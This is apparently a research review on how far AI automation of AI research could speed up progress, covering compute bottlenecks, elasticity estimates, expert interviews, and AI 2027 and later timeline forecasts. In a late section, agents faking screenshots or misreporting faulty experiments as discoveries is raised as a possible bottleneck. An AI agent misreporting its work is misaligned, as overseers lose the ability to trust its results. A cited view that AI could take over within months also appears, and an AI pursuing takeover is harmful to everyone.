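At a tenfold uplift, the rows differ by less than a factor of two. The dispute is mostly about what happens later, when AI supplies hundreds or thousands of times as much labour as people do, but it also matters for Cotra's estimate. Making methods improve 2.5 times as fast takes an uplift of 6.3 under Cobb-Douglas, 7.7 at σ = 0.83 and 14 at σ = 0.67, and is impossible at σ = 0.5. If AI really has doubled Anthropic's pace, compute can't be as tight a limit as the top row implies, at least with equal weights.

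### The manufacturing estimate and Davidson's reply

Researchers at Epoch AI cited what has become the sceptics' best-known number, an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is σ = 0.7. If the same value applied to AI research, it would cap research at about six times its present speed. Ideas would also keep getting harder to find, so even that speed wouldn't last.

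Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, thinks estimates from factories are a poor guide to automated research. In the studies behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, but AI could provide workers who think faster and have better ideas. Estimates over longer periods tend to find weaker bottlenecks because firms reorganise around whatever has become plentiful, and automated researchers might do that in weeks.

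He also argues that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means to run them. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. Better methods would then relax the compute limit that is supposed to stop further improvement.

A sceptic can reply that researchers can learn what they need to know only from experiments close to the size of the largest models, and that these experiments grow along with the models. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of compute, so the world could run fewer such experiments as the past decade went on, yet methods didn't improve any more slowly. This is a strong argument against a hard limit, but the number of researchers rose steeply in those years, which could have hidden a milder one.

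Davidson also finds a ceiling below ten implausible, because unlimited expert labour could, for example, stop bad experiments early or optimise every part of the software. He bases this judgement on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. His best guess puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, the bottom three rows of the table. Even so, he gives only a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone could produce a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year.

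In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment to argue for a large speedup. They describe an AI company with today's compute but far fewer researchers and much less time. Most people would expect it to make much less progress. If so, a company with far more researchers, working much faster, should make much more. The comparison is helpful, but someone can consistently expect a large slowdown in the first case and only a modest speedup in the second. At σ = 0.67, for example, cutting labour to a tenth makes research 4.3 times slower, while ten times the labour makes it only 2.3 times faster.

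### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the factory number with one from AI research. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how these companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Compute and labor are substitutes if companies buy far more compute per employee when its relative price falls, and complements if they hardly change the mix.

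The answer depended on how they defined the input. With raw compute, σ was 2.58, which would mean that researchers and compute can easily replace each other. When they instead counted near-frontier experiments, dividing research compute by the compute used for training, σ was −0.10. Chips became cheaper over time, but the largest training runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

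Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, better software can't set off runaway progress on fixed hardware unless each improvement makes the next one proportionally easier to find. If improvements did get easier in this way, human researchers could have set off runaway progress by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

The data aren't good enough to show which definition is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. The weakest figure is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu estimated from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect σ if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because using a fixed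 ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

Past improvements in methods provide some separate evidence for the sceptics. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post by researchers from the University of Chicago's XLab, finds that the largest improvements needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Researchers couldn't find them in small experiments and then scale them up. This makes it less likely that many small experiments could replace a few large ones, as Davidson hopes. But researchers made these discoveries when compute was growing quickly, so they had little reason to look for improvements that work at a small scale.

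### Work from 2026

By September 2026, Whitfill and Wu themselves regarded the question as open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they wrote with Cunningham and others, describes the 2025 estimates as inconclusive. The paper also reports an estimate that experiments took up about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Different definitions may explain part of the contrast with the earlier one-to-three ratio, but the discrepancy shows how little outsiders know about one of the two main inputs.

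Agents also use compute. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Nobody has published how large that share is now. If it becomes large, every extra agent will take chips away from the experiments it is supposed to speed up.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the speedup from AI can sustain itself, so that progress keeps accelerating without more staff or compute. A company could work at twice its old pace for years without meeting that condition. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling the efficiency of training methods adds about 4.5 points. Since methods have improved about as fast as research effort has grown, each doubling of efficiency must lead to at least a doubling of research effort to meet the condition, or about 15% more effort per index point.

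For comparison, they take the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives about 9% per point, so doubling efficiency would raise effort by only about half. Even that estimate is generous, because staff probably overstated their uplift and labour is only one part of research effort. But the 9% is an average over more than a year in which agents improved greatly, and the effect per point was probably higher at the end. Lifland and colleagues conclude from METR's later report that the effect must have risen recently.

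The paper also applies Amdahl's law to the training software. AI is better at improving some parts of it than others, especially where a computer can check the result quickly. If two necessary processes each use compute, and agents reduce the compute needed for only one, the other soon accounts for nearly all the compute used. Some parts also have little room for improvement, since code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Progress could therefore come in spurts that fade when agents run out of easy parts to improve. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic up to October, but that doesn't rule out a spurt that had not yet ended.

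AI companies could test much of this directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and comparing what they achieve. Ho and Whitfill also proposed randomised compute budgets. To vary labour, a company could use agents instead of human researchers, since it can assign a team ten more agents for a month far more easily than ten more people. It would be even easier to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

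## Forecasts and expert judgement

Nobody has good data on how tightly compute limits AI research, so forecasts of the speedup rely heavily on expert judgement. In 2024, AI researchers who considered the same scenario disagreed by more than a factor of ten. In November 2026, several forecasters brought their dates forward by a year or more, largely because of METR's report on one company.

### Interviews with AI researchers

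For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work and how much of it AI might take over within five years. Two predicted that agents would write code and run experiments from a plain-language description, which could automate half or more of their current work. Two others expected only modest help from better coding assistants, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. The other four expected something in between.

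All eight expected AI to automate mainly coding and debugging, not forming hypotheses or analysing results. They disagreed mostly about when agents could run well-defined experiments, and whether partial automation would help much before then. The two optimists' forecasts about coding have proved more accurate. The group's expectation that AI would help more with coding than with ideas also seems fairly accurate, since Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had mainly sped up its engineering.

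Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a much more extreme case. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person. The copies could do anything a person can do with a computer and the internet, including navigating operating systems, so the scenario assumes complete interface control. Compute for experiments grew at its usual rate, and the copies ran on separate compute.

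The researchers then estimated how long a given amount of ordinary progress would take. Dividing the usual time by their answers gives the speedup.

| Researcher | 3 years of progress | 10 years of progress | Other periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 to 2.5 | 3 (30 years) |
| 2 | | | 3.3 (5 years) |
| 3 | | | 20 (60 years) |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 | |
| 5 | 3 | 5 to 10 | |

Forethought summarises this as 2 to 20 times, although the lowest answer was 1.5.

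Most of the researchers considered the running time of experiments the main limit, but they disagreed about how much more a company could learn from the same compute. One thought that assigning people and chips to better projects would speed up a project by 5%, while another thought it could speed one up by a factor of 10 to 100. Estimates of the gain from eliminating bugs ranged from 5% to a factor of five.

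These answers imply a tighter compute limit than the Cobb-Douglas rule Kwa used. Under that rule, thinking 30 times as fast would make research about 6.5 times as fast (30<sup>0.55</sup>), even without the extra copies. Four of the five researchers gave at least one figure lower than that. But the interviewers found all five through their own professional networks, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

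### The 2025 workshop

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half. The workshop report, by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, doesn't give a consensus estimate. It describes four ways automation could go:

- AI takes over more and more of the work, and the gain in productivity grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond.
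- AI takes over more and more of the work, but each improvement gets harder to find and progress levels off.
- AI automates coding and experiments but not other necessary work, so people still set the pace, as in Amdahl's law.
- Research speeds up, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or an earlier plateau. Toner and colleagues concluded that new evidence might not settle the matter, because each side could explain away results that didn't fit.

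They give the example of computer use, where leading models struggled with a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that scores would soon catch up.

The second prediction was largely right about clicking and short desktop tasks. But Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed only about a fifth of the long workflows in OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, so a sceptic can now point to those instead. The sceptic's best reply is that the tasks AI automates first may be unusually easy to describe and check, in which case rapid progress on them is weak evidence about the rest.

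### What AI 2027 predicted

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, follows a fictional company whose AI improves until it far surpasses people. In the scenario, the computer-use agents of mid-2025 are personal assistants that order food and add up spreadsheets, and few people use them. Separate coding and research agents get less publicity but start to transform their fields.

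The AI 2027 scenario forecast a score of 65% on OSWorld for mid-2025, up from 38% for OpenAI's Operator. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) reported that the best score by mid-July was 45.2%. The post suggested that if the whole scenario ran at half speed, self-improving AI would arrive in 2029 instead of 2027. One of the scenario's authors replied that "mid-2025" had meant the end of August, and agreed that the result should lengthen timelines slightly.

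The score then jumped to 70% on 3 October, about a month after that deadline. The agent that set this record made ten attempts at each task on the corrected benchmark and chose the best, so the comparison is generous. Even so, the July post had taken a delay of a month or two as a sign that everything might take twice as long. The forecast about users was also roughly right. That autumn, *Checking in on AI-2027* found that personal agents could make purchases on some shopping platforms but weren't yet in wide use.

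Other forecasts for OSWorld were close or slightly too high. In June 2025, the median forecast from 11 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 72.3%, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 62.9% to 82.3%. The October score was already within that range. Around the same time, an online extrapolation from METR's time horizons gave more than 80% by the end of the year. Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% by June 2026, so that forecast was probably a few months early.

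*AI 2027* measures research speedups with a "progress multiplier", which covers better training methods but not growth in compute. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week with AI brings as much progress in methods as a week and a half without it. In the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own predictions, gives 1.9 for the end of 2026.

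*AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to methods, so only half of the extra speed in methods carries over to overall progress. The overall pace would be 1.25 times normal in early 2026, 1.45 times at the end of the year and 2 times in January 2027. METR's estimate for Anthropic also covers the overall pace, so these are the figures to compare it with.

The AI Futures Project has graded the scenario twice. In February 2026, it found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. It also found that research uplift was behind schedule, mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. In August, it put the speed at 70% to 90%. The two grades aren't directly comparable because the second left out the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, some of which had been too optimistic.

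### Who was too optimistic?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by different groups. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Developments that leaders predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

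Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027.

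The OSWorld forecasts don't fit this pattern, and neither do the 2025 forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. *AI 2027* predicted 85% on it by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Forecasters in a separate survey expected 88% by the end of the year, and the actual figure was 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the survey's median forecasts were mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. Half of the survey's respondents expected human-level AI by 2030, so they were more bullish than most of the people Todd scored.

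Forecasters were also better at predicting AI's effect on the wider world. Most expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that the effect hasn't been large. Their record therefore gives much more reason to expect surprises on tasks that a computer can mark than in messier work.

### Revisions in 2026

Members of the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts later during 2025. But in April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

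In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced a simple way to forecast this date. They start with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and subtract one to get AI's contribution. They assume that this contribution doubles at regular intervals. If coding uplift is *U* now, an automated coder requires *U*<sub>AC</sub>, and each doubling takes *d* months, then

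months remaining = *d* × log₂((*U*<sub>AC</sub> − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. This gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Only the current uplift varies in the table.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Origin of the figure | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from METR's late-2025 trial | Spring 2030 |
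| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 |

Large errors in the estimate of today's uplift therefore move the forecast date by only a year or two. The doubling time matters at least as much, and the best evidence for it comes from repeated staff surveys at Anthropic. The trend in these surveys can still be right if employees always exaggerate by the same amount, but if they have started to exaggerate more, the estimated doubling time is too short.

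Estimates of the overall research speedup were still low in spring 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reported that Ryan Greenblatt thought AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, rather than the four times their survey suggested. Todd calculated that this would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Raising 1.6 to the power of 0.55, Greenblatt's own exponent for labour, gives 1.3, and *My picture of the present in AI* had put the speedup at 1.15 to 1.2.

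METR's November report implies a speedup from AI of about 1.7. This estimate and the spring ones could both be right if AI's contribution more than tripled in about half a year, from 0.2 to 0.7. The spring estimates could also have been too low, or METR's could be too high. METR wouldn't be surprised if the total acceleration, including the part that AI didn't cause, were only 1.3.

Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts on 10 November, mainly because of METR's estimate. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given an even chance of such a researcher before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

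They calculate that a pace of 1.7 is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The simple conversion above gives a lead of only about two months, since 1.7 lies between the scenario's figures for December 2026 and January 2027.

Their forecasts come from several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to study) | July or September 2027 |
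| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data about Anthropic and several depend directly on METR's estimate. If that estimate is too high, the dates from those that depend on it are probably all too early.

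The February date is especially fragile. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the full model had put the chance of a pace of 1.7 or more in November 2026 below 4%, so keeping only the simulations that match that pace selects its most extreme cases. When an uncertain measurement is this far from a model's prediction, part of the gap is probably measurement error, which is a reason to assume a pace somewhat below 1.7. Lifland and colleagues also found that the date moves later if they require the simulations to match a pace of 1.2 in May. They examined why their model had been wrong but couldn't reach strong conclusions.

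Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in every field, by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz notes that many sceptics remain.

### How much depends on interface control

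None of these forecasts gives interface control a number of its own, and most depend mainly on coding or research judgement.

| Forecast | Interface control | Coding and research judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Owen's interviews | Included only as part of engineering work | Coding first, with ideas much harder |
| Forethought's interviews | Assumed to be complete | Assumed to equal the existing staff |
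| The 2025 workshop | An example of a possible bottleneck | The main dispute |
| *AI 2027* | Forecast separately, for personal assistants | The source of the research speedup |
| August 2026 update | Not a separate input | Coding uplift, time horizon and company revenue |
| November 2026 update | Not a separate input | Mainly research taste and staff uplift |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* attributes the eventual speedup of AI research in 2027 to coding agents, so a high or low OSWorld score would be only weak evidence for or against the scenario's argument.

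Interface control affects the forecasts indirectly. If an agent saves an engineer an hour of clicking, that hour should show up in the uplift the engineer reports. Interface control probably matters more for reaching the milestones than for the speedup along the way, because a company with human engineers can have one of them fill in a form that an agent can't handle. If a company relied on AI alone, its agents would have to handle even rare steps that require a screen, or the company would have to eliminate those steps.

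### The compounding argument

Most forecasts of very fast progress assume a feedback loop. AI already speeds up AI research. Faster research produces better agents sooner, and those agents speed up research further. If each round adds more speed than the growing difficulty of research takes away, progress keeps accelerating until it reaches some limit. For this to lead to superintelligence, the limit has to be far above human ability, and skill at AI research has to carry over to other fields or help AI learn them quickly.

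A commenter on the newsletter Interconnects defends the version in *AI 2027*, arguing that AI could plausibly automate all research engineering within a few years, and that people without AI's help would then need perhaps five more years to build AI that can do all AI research. If the automated engineers made research five times as fast, for example, those five years would shrink to one. This version depends on how much engineering alone can speed up research, and compute and research judgement could limit that speedup.

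Cotra writes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A simple calculation shows how dates this early can arise. Suppose AI's contribution to the pace grows by the same factor with every fixed amount of progress. If the pace was *v*<sub>0</sub> six months ago and is *v*<sub>1</sub> now, it becomes infinite after

6 × *L*<sub>1</sub> / (*L*<sub>0</sub> − *L*<sub>1</sub>) months, where *L* = ln(*v* / (*v* − 1))

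Progress can't really become infinitely fast, so this is the latest date by which the assumption must fail.

| Pace in May 2026 | Pace in November 2026 | Months until the formula breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 1.4 | 1.7 | 15 |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 1.2 | 1.25 | 53 |

The first row combines Todd's estimate from the spring with the figure from METR's report. The last row uses the low end of METR's range. METR's uncertainty alone can move the date from next spring to 2031, even if the compounding argument is right.

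### Objections to the extrapolation

Ideas get harder to find, and Cotra argues that AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain a doubled pace of research. *AI 2027* also allows for diminishing returns. It considers an AI that makes research on methods 100 times as fast, so that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every 3.65 days. The cost might halve only five to ten times before research reached its limits, but that would still make training 32 to 1,024 times cheaper within a few weeks. There could thus be a very large jump before diminishing returns ended the acceleration.

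Forethought's interviewees stressed limited compute more than any other objection. It applies to training as well as experiments, since a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from a better training method. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its model only in August 2026, which lowered the model's probability of very fast takeoffs. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead also gives a 25% chance that overlooked steps in research would lengthen the period between an automated coder and AI that beats top experts to at least six months.

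The evidence for acceleration comes mostly from tasks with checkable answers, so research judgement could still hold progress back. The August update cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste. These results weaken that concern, but the tasks also had verifiable answers. Halstead suggests that honesty and sound reasoning could become the bottleneck instead. Even if agents write code quickly, a company can't hand its research to them if they fake screenshots or mistake a faulty experiment for a discovery.

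A deliberate slowdown could also break the cycle. Since August, the AI Futures Project has said explicitly that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically possible. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies aren't on track to make such an AI safe. Christiano also wants a pause. OpenAI's pause in September lasted less than two weeks, which was too short to change any of these dates much. A year-long pause would move all of them. A company that stopped large training runs but kept its agents working on better methods would be delayed by less than the length of its pause.
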